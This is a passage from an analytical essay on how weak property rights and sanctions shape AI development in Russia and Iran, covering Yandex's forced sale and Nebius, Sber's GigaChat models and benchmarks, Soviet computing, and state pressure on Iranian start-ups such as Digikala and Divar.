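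The other $2 billion or so is the gap between the market value of the returned shares and their price in the deal. How much of that the people who gave up those shares lost depends on the terms they got. Many Russian investors swapped their shares for shares in the new Russian company and may have lost little. About 100 shareholders sued the consortium's trustee over terms they considered discriminatory.

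Both estimates start from the market value in early 2024, which the war and the expected forced sale had already lowered. Yandex was worth about $30 billion in late 2021. Measured from that value, the loss on the Russian businesses is around $23 billion, but most of that loss would have happened without any discount rule, because of the war, the sanctions and a worldwide drop in technology shares. A range of $2 billion to $4 billion is more reasonable for the forced discount alone.

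The sale meets the definition of expropriation used here, even though Volozh wanted to leave and every foreign owner from an "unfriendly" country faced the same rule. The loss was partial, which is easier for an investor to bear than outright seizure, as the earlier data-centre example showed. Borrowed law let the old shareholders keep the cash and the foreign businesses, though it did not save the Russian ones. Volozh could then start again with $2.8 billion, which few AI founders have had.

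### Nebius after the split

Nebius finds sites with electricity, fills them with Nvidia chips and rents the computing power to companies that train or run AI models. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025). Two months later Nebius (2025) announced a five-year agreement with Meta worth about $3 billion. It later signed another five-year deal with Meta worth up to $27 billion. S&P Global (2026) reported that the company had more than $45 billion in long-term contracts by June 2026.

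Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $1.96 billion, up from $302 million a year earlier. Nebius made an operating profit of $50 million in the third quarter, but interest and a one-off financing charge turned that into a loss of $37.5 million.

ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the quarter, says that Nebius has contracts for 4 gigawatts of power and wants 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Four gigawatts is 20 times what a training job the size of Grok 4's would have needed in 2025, but Nebius has only reserved this power, and its running data centres use far less. A year earlier, the company planned to have only 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt connected by the end of 2026, and it has since delayed some outside capacity, including part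 of a project in New Jersey, until 2027.

Nebius forecasts 2027 revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion and capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion. The forecast worried shareholders. The share price fell 31 percent in three days, to $107.13 on 16 November (Phillips, *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue*, 2026). On 3 December it was $113.47 (EconoTimes, *Nebius Shares Gain 11% Thursday as Five-Day Advance Hits 23%*, 2026).

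The company's market value can be estimated from its accounts. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report, gives the quarterly loss as $0.13 a share, which implies about 290 million shares. At the December price, the company's market value was about $33 billion. In January 2025, the Volozh family trust's 13.1 percent stake was worth $1.1 billion, which implies a market value of $8.4 billion.

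Institutions matter most in how Nebius raises money. The company expects customers to pay $10 billion in advance in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027. It expects these payments, together with loans secured on contracts and its own cash, to cover 75 to 85 percent of next year's capital spending. A customer who pays for machines before they are running takes the same kind of risk as the investor in the hold-up problem. Customers and lenders both have to believe that a court would enforce their contracts. This financing is better evidence for Kiselev's argument than the share price, because it would be very hard to copy in Moscow.

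### The company that stayed in Russia

Yandex has grown under its new owners. Яндекс (2026), the company's third-quarter report, shows nine-month revenue up 16 percent and adjusted net profit up 46 percent. The table compares Yandex and Nebius over the first nine months of 2026, with roubles converted at 80.87 to the dollar, the rate that Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026) shows for 29 October.

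| | Yandex in Russia | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $14.5 billion | $1.96 billion |
| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 16 percent | 549 percent |
| Adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation | $3.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Capital investment | $1.4 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Approximate market value | $18 billion | $33 billion |

(Yandex's market value comes from the average price it paid to buy back shares between July and late October, and Nebius's from the price on 3 December.)

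Nebius invested 11 times as much as Yandex on one-seventh of the revenue. At its current rate of capital spending, Yandex would need more than three years to pay for the $6 billion data centre described earlier, even if it spent the money on nothing else. Nebius spent enough in nine months to pay for two and a half of them.

Lack of money does not fully explain Yandex's caution. It held 318 billion roubles ($3.9 billion) in cash and short-term deposits at the end of September and had almost no net debt. It reported a 32 percent return on the capital invested in its businesses. In September its shareholders approved 42 billion roubles in dividends for the first half of the year.

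Owners who fear losing a company have reason to take cash out early, so the dividends fit the theory of insecure property. But they would also make sense for a company that cannot easily buy the best chips and already dominates a limited home market. Yandex also still spends on risky projects. Its self-driving division lost 18.6 billion roubles before interest, tax and depreciation in nine months, and the company plans to keep developing its own AI models.

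In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres in less than a week. Yandex halted operations at Sasovo and Vladimir and lost several modules at Kaluga, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Kyiv described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The Sasovo site reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). By 29 October Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services, but it withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for the year.

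### Institutions, sanctions or the AI boom

Kiselev cites Nebius as evidence that Russians can build successful technology companies once they work under better institutions. The comparison with Yandex is much weaker as an experiment than it looks, even though the two companies have the same founder and many of the same engineers.

Only 1,300 people went with the Dutch company, equal to about 4 percent of the 31,000 core staff Yandex employs today. Most already worked on foreign businesses, and they had cash that a larger company had earned in Russia over 25 years. A random group of Russian engineers who moved to Amsterdam with nothing would probably have done worse.

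Sanctions account for as much of the difference between the two companies as courts do. Nebius can buy Nvidia's newest chips and sell to Microsoft, and a company in Moscow could do neither even if Russia had independent judges. Western governments also decided whether Volozh could run Nebius.

The AI boom may explain even more. Nebius kept four businesses under the same founder and the same laws, and they have not done equally well. Analysts' forecasts reported by S&P Global put 2026 revenue at $3.4 billion, with $3.3 billion from computing infrastructure and only about 3 percent of the total from the other businesses. This is a rough test, because Nebius gave up control of Toloka in 2025 and self-driving cars take years to earn money. Still, all four businesses had good institutions, and the only one to grow rapidly sold computing power, which AI companies were eager to buy.

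Other firms founded by people who left Russia complicate the argument further. Kiselev mentions Plata, a fast-growing digital bank whose founders all worked at Tinkoff, the bank whose founder said he had to sell under pressure. He writes that Plata and Nebius prefer places where institutions restrain governments and elites. But Plata began in Mexico, which the World Justice Project ranks in the lower part of its rule of law index, not far from Russia. Durov expanded the messaging service Telegram to a billion users while based in Dubai, where voters cannot remove the ruler. Plata's founders and Durov needed governments that would leave them alone, and they found them in places without especially strong courts.

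Kiselev replies that sanctions should not be treated as an alternative explanation to bad institutions, because bad institutions helped cause them. Russia's rulers chose to invade Ukraine, and no parliament, court or newspaper could stop them. The sanctions, the loss of foreign customers and the drone strikes all followed from that decision. I accept most of this as an argument about unaccountable elites, but it does not show that weak property rights were to blame. China's leaders are similarly unaccountable, yet they have not put their technology companies through a comparable war.

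The years before 2022 are therefore better evidence about the effect of property rights than the years since. Yandex could then buy American chips and had foreign shareholders, but the state could block its sale and put pressure on its news service. It grew into a $30 billion company with serious AI research. It did not become a frontier lab, but most countries with much better courts did not produce one either.

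Nebius has not become a frontier lab either. It has the capital and compute that a lab would need, but it rents the compute to others. The terms of the sale may have pushed it towards this business, since TASS reported that the Dutch company could not create services similar to Yandex's for five years. Its success is evidence that Russian-trained managers can finance and run data centres on a scale that Yandex has never attempted in Russia, but whether they could also train a leading model is untested.

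## Soviet computing and Sber's GigaChat: technology built by the state

A government can avoid the hold-up problem by owning the lab. The Soviet state developed nearly all its technology this way. Russia is now trying a version of this through Sber, the state-controlled bank that trains the GigaChat models.

### Weapons, rockets and computers

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States did, and launched the first satellite in 1957. It was early in computing too. By the end of 1950 Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working electronic computer, the first in continental Europe. Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, could perform about a million operations a second.

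But Soviet institutes designed many kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. IBM had addressed the same problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of large and small machines that shared software. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy it, although Lebedev objected. The decision was sensible because Soviet users could then run the many programs IBM's customers had written. However, the first copies reached users in about 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries, and IBM had already announced a successor. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, its semiconductor industry was 10 to 15 years behind, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

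Differences in customers explain much of the contrast with weapons. A bomb had one customer, which knew what it wanted, would pay almost any price and could see whether the product worked. Office and factory computers improved elsewhere because thousands of buyers complained, wrote their own programs and could switch suppliers. Soviet users took the machines that planners allocated to them, while factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets. Soviet computing stayed strong where the military was the customer. In March 1961, for example, a computer from Lebedev's institute guided an interceptor that destroyed a ballistic missile warhead in flight.

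Building AI resembles building both weapons and computers. A lab can aim for a high benchmark score as a weapons institute aims for a successful test, and a government can fund the attempt. But labs also learn from customers who use their models for real work and from researchers who move between rivals. If the Soviet pattern holds, a state lab should do well on well-known benchmarks and worse on long, unfamiliar tasks.

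### Graham's argument about milk and cows

At an economic forum in St Petersburg in 2016, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, asked the historian Loren Graham whether Russia could compete with the West. Graham, whose diagnosis Kiselev adopted, said it could not. *Do you want milk without a cow*, a report of the session on the Russian website Eternal youth, quotes him as saying that Russians were trying to "get milk without a cow". He meant that they wanted new technology without the political and economic conditions that sustain it.

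Graham had set out his evidence in an earlier talk, *Why Does Russia Have So Much Trouble Modernizing?* Russians built the first steam locomotives outside England, yet by 1855 Russia had 653 miles of railway, compared with 8,054 in England and 17,398 in the United States. Pavel Yablochkov lit the avenues of Paris with electric lamps, then failed to build a business selling them in Russia. The Soviet physicists Alexander Prokhorov and Nikolai Basov shared a Nobel Prize for the research behind the laser, but around 2000 Russia had 1 to 1.5 percent of the world laser market.

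Besides the institutional failings that Kiselev cites, Graham blames corruption and a shortage of investors willing to take risks. He also gives causes that have little to do with property. Soviet planners put most research in the institutes of the Academy of Sciences and left teaching to the universities, which he considers a tragic mistake. Many Russian scientists look down on business. One, who held more than 50 international patents, told interviewers that he was content once he had published or patented an idea, and that applying it was not his concern.

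Graham's examples form a striking pattern, but they cannot show which cause matters most. They come from tsarist, Soviet and post-Soviet Russia, which had very different rules about who could own a factory. He also does not count how often inventors in other countries failed to profit from their ideas, so we cannot tell how unusual Russia is. His model for reform is South Korea, which he says became a democracy while it modernised, but much of its industrial growth came under military rulers, before the free presidential election of 1987. The exceptions fit the argument about customers better. Russell's 2014 review of Graham's book *Lonely Ideas* identifies space science and armaments as the fields in which Russia may not lag.

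### What Sber has built

Russia's National Wealth Fund owns half of Sber plus one share (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*), and private shareholders own the rest. Sber made a net profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles ($17 billion) in 2024. Even after paying half of that in dividends, it could have afforded the $6 billion data centre described earlier if a supplier had been willing to sell it the chips.

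Sber's models have grown quickly. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its development team, describes an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber's technical description of a later model, gives a total of 702 billion. On 6 July 2026 the bank released a smaller model with 432 billion parameters, which Ведомости covered in *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November, with 708 billion.

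These models use only some of their parameters for each token, or fragment of a word, so they do less work than their total size suggests. In each specialised layer, GigaChat 4 uses eight of 256 groups of parameters, called experts, plus one that it always uses, for a total of about 41 billion parameters per token across the model. The Russian technology report *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров* (Antipov, 2026) says that Sber set out to train it on about 20 trillion tokens, up from about 11 trillion for the previous generation.

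Those figures allow a rough estimate of the computing power involved. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the main training run needed

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and about one hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier, training would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million, excluding later training stages and failed experiments.

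Dobrynin (2025) reported in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* that, according to a source close to Sber's AI team, the bank had gathered about 9,000 graphics chips since February 2022. These could finish GigaChat 4's main training run in 16 days if they were all Nvidia H100s, or in around seven weeks if they were all older A100s, which are about a third as fast. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 9,000 H100s more than four years. Sber can therefore follow the American leaders, but it cannot train at the scale they had reached by 2025.

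### How good GigaChat is

Sber's technical report compares GigaChat 4 with its predecessor and with several foreign open-weight models. The scores below are percentages from Antipov and Faisal.

| Test | Task | GigaChat 4 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 80.9 | 64.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working through a command line | 71.3 | 30.3 | 61.8 |
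| HLE | Hard academic questions | 23.9 | – | 43.4 |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 35.4 | – | 74.3 |

GigaChat 4 more than doubled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench, where it almost matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (71.7) and trailed a model from the French company Mistral (77.8). Sber also reports that GigaChat 4 beat every rival tested in Russian conversation, scoring 86 points to 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). But Sber left the strongest Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, and the leading American models out of its comparisons.

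Sber's lag behind the Americans can still be estimated at 12 to 16 months, roughly twice that of the best Chinese labs, though different test set-ups make the estimate imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4 did. Grok 4 had passed GigaChat 4's score on HLE by July 2025, 16 months before GigaChat 4. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the technical description of Sber's previous model, reports an average score of 60.1 on 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had come out seven months before. DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven or eight months behind the Americans, which puts Sber's July model about 15 months behind them.

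That is better than Kiselev suggested in July, before GigaChat 4 came out, when he described Russian AI as niche products. The results also resemble the Soviet pattern. The model does well on SWE-bench, a famous public test, but scores less than half as high as DeepSeek's model on the long projects in DeepSWE. State ownership may not be the reason, though, because private labs also train for famous tests.

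Earlier models had impressed users less. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of Arena, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

Sber may find it harder to attract customers than to train the model. Companies can download GigaChat 4 free and run it on their own servers, but US sanctions on Sber discourage foreign companies from using it. In 2025 Gref said most Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI". In 2023 the government said it would require companies to use AI to receive federal subsidies, but it never enacted the rule.

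### How much comes from China

A developer who borrows another lab's published design still has to pay for the whole training run, while one who starts from that lab's trained weights avoids most of that cost. Accounts of Russian AI often don't distinguish between the two. Dubow (2025), in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, writes that DeepSeek's code is the basis of one GigaChat model, and The Russia Program repeats reports that Sber's models are Chinese ones with extra training. *GigaChat Family* instead describes training from scratch with a design that draws on DeepSeek's published research. GigaChat 4 uses a DeepSeek method for handling long documents.

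The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and also concluded that GigaChat was not built on foreign weights. It found that the models from Yandex, T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff), the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries are all built on Alibaba's Qwen, as bne IntelliNews reported in *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

Yandex, the private company with the longest experience in Russian AI, has moved towards adapting foreign models, while the state bank Sber still trains its own. Yandex trained YaLM 100B from scratch in 2022 and launched its successor, YandexGPT, the following year. According to its documentation, it built a later model from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B and its current Alice AI model from those of Qwen3-235B. Yandex says that using the Qwen weights made a full training cycle for Alice about ten times shorter.

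In July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that allows for both approaches by defining two kinds of Russian AI. A Russian company must develop and deploy a "sovereign" model entirely by itself and keep the data on servers in Russia. A "national" model may use open-source foreign components, so this category seems to suit models built on Qwen. The law also lets developers train on publicly available data without infringing copyright, leaves labelling of AI-generated content voluntary and makes the digital ministry the only regulator.

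Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, argued that the law would cement the dominance of Sber and Yandex and leave too much to the government's discretion. Her company is an interested party, but the concern is reasonable, because if officials decide which models count as sovereign, a newcomer will need their approval as well as a good product.

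### Shortages of people, money, chips and power

About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022, roughly 10 percent of the country's technology workforce, according to the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. AI probably lost a larger share of its workers. Anna Fedosova, a founder who now works in Prague, told the Journal that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers had gone, though that is one emigrant's guess. Many of the specialists behind Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, also left soon after its launch in 2022, and one of them joked to Dobrynin's source that nearly all of Russia's best people in the field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan.

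Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion, over 200 times as much. The gap in spending on equipment is even larger. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026.

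Russian companies cannot use much of the available money to buy the hardware they need. The Journal found in UN trade data that Russia's imports of graphics chips and other parts for AI were 84 percent below their pre-war level in 2024. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of what remained, up from 22 percent in 2021. Companies also bought Nvidia servers through intermediaries, but Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that this trade shrank from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Sber's instructions for running GigaChat 4 call for 16 H100 chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to Russia.

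Russian factories cannot supply the missing chips. Russian manufacturers hope to make chips with 28-nanometre features by 2030, while the leading foreign manufacturers are already moving to 2 nanometres. Chinese chip designers serve their domestic customers first, and Chinese companies that could manufacture Russian designs fear American sanctions.

Russia has plenty of electricity, but not where AI developers most need it. The Russia Program puts the grid-connected capacity of the country's data centres at about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, only 1 percent of national generating capacity. bne IntelliNews gives a lower range of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. Utilities have refused to connect new data centres around Moscow, where most AI developers work. Banks said in 2024 that finding land there or in St Petersburg for a 60-megawatt site could take three years. A Grok 4-sized training job would need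 more than three times that power. Companies could train models in regions with spare electricity, so this obstacle looks easier to remove than the lack of chips.

### What was already wrong before 2022

The war and sanctions clearly caused the sudden loss of chips and people. Before the invasion, Sber openly bought Nvidia supercomputers in 2019 and 2021. Dobrynin's source thought Russia then had a chance to become a world leader in image generation.

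Russia was already well behind in language models before the chip embargo. Yandex published YaLM 100B two years after the larger GPT-3, using chips it had bought before the embargo. GigaChat 4 is perhaps 12 to 16 months behind the American leaders. This comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that sanctions have lengthened the delay. Published Chinese research has probably made up for some of the missing hardware. Sanctions better explain the gap in scale, because Russian companies can't buy enough chips to train models as large as the leaders' or to serve hundreds of millions of users.

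Russia also depended on foreign hardware long before the war. In 2014 Russian customers spent about 300 billion roubles on IT infrastructure, and roughly 90 percent of it went to foreign suppliers. Russian firms designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, but TSMC made them in Taiwan. When TSMC stopped deliveries in 2022, more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors were stranded there. The break-up of the Soviet Union explains part of this weakness, because it left many electronics plants in Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states, and better courts in Russia would not have brought them back.

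Weak property rights are a more plausible explanation for the shortage of private capital. In 2003 the state arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, and state-owned Rosneft later acquired the main assets of his oil company, Yukos. Software founders, unlike oil companies, could leave the country, and many did. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine then scared off most of the remaining foreign investors. Dubow dates Russia's isolation to the annexation of Crimea in 2014, so foreign policy also caused some of the damage before 2022.

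### The case for using other countries' models

A country in Russia's position can reasonably decide not to compete at the frontier. T-Bank says that building on an existing model saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training one from scratch. Companies can then use their scarce chips to serve customers and have their engineers work on Russian speech, law and banking. Weights that a company has already downloaded also keep working if the supplier suspends deliveries and support, as Microsoft, Oracle and SAP did within months of the invasion. Graham's own talk offers the approach some support, closing with a remark by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that growth depends less on where ideas first appear than on where people develop them.

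This approach also avoids the long delay that was the worst feature of the Soviet decision to copy IBM's System/360. Soviet engineers spent years reproducing machines that IBM was about to replace. A Russian bank can start adapting a Chinese model the day it is released, so it lags by weeks or months, as long as Chinese labs keep publishing their best work.

Russia cannot control whether Alibaba and DeepSeek keep releasing their models' weights. If they stopped, Yandex could keep using the weights it has but would slowly fall behind. Putin said in late 2025 that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems", yet about a year earlier he had ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI. Sber's more expensive approach insures against losing access to Chinese models by keeping a team in Russia that can train a large model without foreign weights.

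Adaptation does not overcome Graham's objection either. A better model raises productivity only if factories, shops and hospitals reorganise their work around it, and their owners must pay for that before they see any return. An owner who expects to lose a successful business has little reason to invest, even when the model is free.

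## Iran's internet companies: successful start-ups under pressure from insiders

Kiselev writes that members of Iran's elite "simply expropriated" its successful internet businesses and that many entrepreneurs gave up. He names no companies but mentions local versions of Amazon and Uber, apparently meaning the retailer Digikala and the ride-hailing app Snapp. The public evidence on five of the best-known firms shows plenty of coercion but no clear case of outright seizure.

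### A market without Amazon or YouTube

American sanctions kept Amazon and Uber out of Iran, and Iranian censors blocked YouTube, so local companies could copy proven ideas without competing against the originals. Fortune (2026), looking back at the boom, describes this as turning sanctions into an advantage. Financial Tribune's *Momentum Fades in Iran's Startup Sector* also credits a young, educated workforce, the spread of smartphones and foreign venture capital.

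| Company | Business | Closest foreign equivalent | Early backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digikala | Online shopping | Amazon | Its founders, then Sarava (2012) and IIIC (2016) |
| Snapp | Ride-hailing | Uber | The mobile operator Irancell and its South African shareholder, MTN |
| Cafe Bazaar | Android apps | Google Play | Sarava, with foreign investors behind it |
| Divar | Classified advertising | Craigslist | Sarava, through the group that also owned Cafe Bazaar |
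| Aparat | Video | YouTube | Its parent company, Saba Idea |

Sarava is a private Iranian investment company. IIIC is a Dutch-registered holding company for European investors, and Digikala says that IIIC put in $100 million, the retailer's first direct foreign investment. One of IIIC's main owners was the Swedish company Pomegranate. According to East-West Digital News' *After-sanction era*, a fund belonging to Vladimir Potanin, whose group later took over Tinkoff's bank in Russia, bought a small stake in Pomegranate. Aparat's funding is the least well documented of the five.

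Through the Dutch company, foreign investors could rely on Dutch law, but only in disputes about IIIC itself. To get their money out, they needed a buyer or a share listing in Tehran. Pomegranate Investment's *Financial Report for the period of 12 months ended April 30, 2020* (2020) says that Digikala and Cafe Bazaar's parent group both applied to list that year. Digikala then had 26 million monthly users, and its sales in rials had more than doubled in a year, but four years later it was still waiting to list.

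### What happened to the owners

In August 2024 the venture arm of MCI, Iran's largest mobile operator, bought 40 percent of Digikala for cash, valuing the retailer at about $500 million. MCI has close ties to the state. In 2009 a consortium linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with large business interests, bought control of MCI's parent company. Sarava sold its shares in Digikala, and the retailer's founders, the brothers Hamid and Saeed Mohammadi, cut their stake from 32 percent to 22. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's national mobile service provider buys into local "Amazon"* (2024) reports that the brothers kept two of the five board seats and continued to run the company with their managers.

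Digikala appears to have faced a pressure campaign in the year before the deal. Iran International's *Iran's Startups In Panic Mode As Shares Go To State-Tied Firms* (2024) reports that the government shut the company down in the summer of 2023 because staff had defied the compulsory hijab. In February 2024 the company faced accusations of blasphemy over the designs on some mugs and shoes, and vigilantes wrote threats on its building. The same month, the editor of the hardline newspaper Kayhan said that the management of companies such as Digikala and Snapp would "fortunately" pass to people "who serve the state".

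But preliminary talks with MCI had begun before the shutdown, more than two years before the sale. The vice president for science said Digikala had asked for help and denied that the government was pressing start-ups to sell, though he had an obvious reason to deny it. The head of a Chamber of Commerce commission on new businesses said inflation, sanctions and emigration had left such companies with few other ways to survive.

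The price does not settle the matter. In April 2020 Pomegranate valued everything IIIC owned at €251 million, including 32.2 percent of Digikala. Even if all IIIC's other holdings had been worthless, Digikala as a whole would have been worth no more than

251 ÷ 0.322 ≈ €780 million.

Its true value in 2020 was lower, and four years of inflation and sanctions followed, so the 2024 price may have been fair. There is no market price to compare it with, as there was for Yandex. The case that the sale was forced rests on its timing and the buyer's connections. Hamid Mohammadi was still chief executive in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's Digikala co-founder invests $857,000 in Didar CRM* (2025).

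Snapp took state-linked money early. Irancell, the second-largest mobile operator, led a funding round for Snapp's parent company, The Fast Mode reported. MTN owns 49 percent of Irancell, and Iran International identifies the majority owner as a subsidiary of the Mostazafan Foundation. The foundation owes its wealth to seizure, having taken over the assets of the shah's family foundation after the 1979 revolution, but Irancell acquired its stake in Snapp by investing. By 2020 the app was handling two million fares a day and MTN owned 43 percent of it, TechCentral reported. If Irancell bought Snapp's shares, as unconfirmed reports claimed in April 2024, an existing backer was increasing its holding.

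MTN's experience at Irancell itself is more worrying for investors. On 8 January 2026, as protests spread across the country, the authorities ordered Irancell to cut communications. Its chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to stop voice calls. According to Billionaires.Africa (2026), the state-backed shareholders replaced him with a former military officer without telling MTN in advance. MTN kept its shares but had no say in who ran the company.

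Cafe Bazaar's owner, Hezardastan, sold the app store in January 2025 to Tapsell, an Iranian advertising company, for an undisclosed price. The government had just unblocked Google Play, which gave Hezardastan a good commercial reason to sell. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's Hezardastan sells Android app store Café Bazaar to local Tapsell* (2025) adds that, according to local social media, two other companies had been in talks to buy it. There is very little evidence that the sale was an expropriation.

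Aparat's founder, Mohammad Javad Shakouri Moghadam, faced prosecution rather than a takeover. In 2020 a court gave him a long prison sentence over a clip in which an interviewer asked children where babies come from. He stayed in the industry, but the case showed anyone running a video site that they could be imprisoned over a single upload.

Divar comes closest to what Kiselev describes. It had about 38 million active users in 2023, nearly half of Iran's population, and foreign investors hold 15 percent of its parent company. Divar refused to hand over users' data without a court order, and the authorities briefly detained one of its executives, Ashkan Armandehi. It also resisted pressure to sell shares to state-linked firms. Iran International's *Revolutionary Guards blocked tech company's stock listing* (2025) cites a person familiar with the company who said one of these firms was partly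 owned by a conglomerate close to Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader at the time.

In March 2025 the Tehran stock exchange cancelled a meeting about Divar's listing because the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence arm objected. Divar replied that the Ministry of Intelligence had approved several similar meetings (Online Marketplaces, *Iranian Military Cancels Marketplace Divar's IPO Application at Short Notice*, 2025). The Guards then told Divar it could list only if its founder, Hessam Armandehi, left. He published the order online in July and said he was staying.

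The Guards have this kind of power even over companies in which they own no shares, as Yeganeh Torbati pointed out in the Washington Post. By the definition used here, they were trying to expropriate Divar, because they sought to control who ran it and offered nothing in return. As of August 2025, they had stopped the listing but had not removed the founder.

The Guards and the ministry disagreed, whereas Olson's argument about the stationary bandit assumes a single ruler. When several agencies can each make demands, none of them suffers the full loss from driving an owner away, and an owner who satisfies one may still offend another. Even the deputy communications minister protested that no one would invest in a digital economy where founders could not stay in their own companies.

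In August 2025 the founders of Digikala, Cafe Bazaar, Divar, the streaming service Filimo (Aparat's sister company) and the travel agency Alibaba (no relation to the Chinese company) wrote to President Masoud Pezeshkian. Iran International's *Iran's innovation space collapsing under pressure, tech leaders warn* (2025) quotes their complaints about sealed offices, revoked licences, arrests and the "forced exit of shareholders and investors". This last complaint is the best support for Kiselev's claim, because it comes from people who know the deals. The published extracts do not show which shareholders had to leave or what, if anything, they were paid.

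### What Iran has in AI

Iran trains strong researchers, but many leave. Azalia Mirhoseini earned her first degree at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and later co-led Google's work on using AI to design chips. Mohammad Norouzi, another Sharif graduate, worked at Google and co-founded Ideogram, a Canadian company that makes an image generator. The founders' letter warned that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were recruiting the skilled workers who remained.

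The government's main project is a national AI platform. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, unveiled a prototype in March 2025, and researchers at Sharif built much of it. Officials said that Iranian companies could build services on the platform and that it would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. That would be useful in a country with frequent shutdowns, but it does not require training a leading model. Private developers have mostly adapted foreign models. Dorna, a Persian-language model that the Iranian company Part released in 2024, is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

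Chips are the tightest constraint. American law has barred Nvidia from selling AI chips to Iran for as long as the chips have existed, so no Iranian company has been able to buy a large Nvidia system openly, as Sber did before 2022. Iran's Simorgh supercomputer started at 0.56 petaflops when it opened in 2021, which eight H100 chips can roughly match at the same numerical precision. That is a tiny fraction of even Sber's computing power. Smugglers can bring in enough hardware to adapt an open-weight model or run one for a modest number of users.

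Money is less of an obstacle for a small lab than for a large one. MCI paid about $200 million for its share of Digikala, nearly 30 times the estimated cost of renting chips for GigaChat 4's main training run. But the $6 billion data centre described earlier would have cost 12 times Digikala's value.

### Why an owner might stay small

The earlier data-centre example treated the risk of seizure as fixed. In a country like Iran it probably rises with size, because a large company has more worth taking and more users whose data the security services want. Suppose an owner can build any number of small data centres. Each costs 1, returns 1.5 if the state leaves it alone, and has to bring in at least 1.1 to be worth building. Suppose too that each one adds 2 percentage points to the chance that the owner loses them all. With *n* data centres, the expected gain above the required return is

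1.5*n*(1 − 0.02*n*) − 1.1*n* = 0.4*n* − 0.03*n*².

This is positive for up to 13 data centres but highest at 7. Each new data centre puts all the others at greater risk, so the owner stops at about half the largest size that would still be profitable. A business that works at any size, such as a classified-advertising site, ends up smaller. A lab that needs ten data centres to train a competitive model may never get built, because the owner would do better with a smaller business of another kind.

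An owner can also look for a powerful ally. If its stake gave MCI a reason to defend Digikala against other parts of the state, then besides cash, the Mohammadi brothers may have got some protection for their shares. This would be the kind of profit-sharing that Haber and his co-authors found in Mexico.

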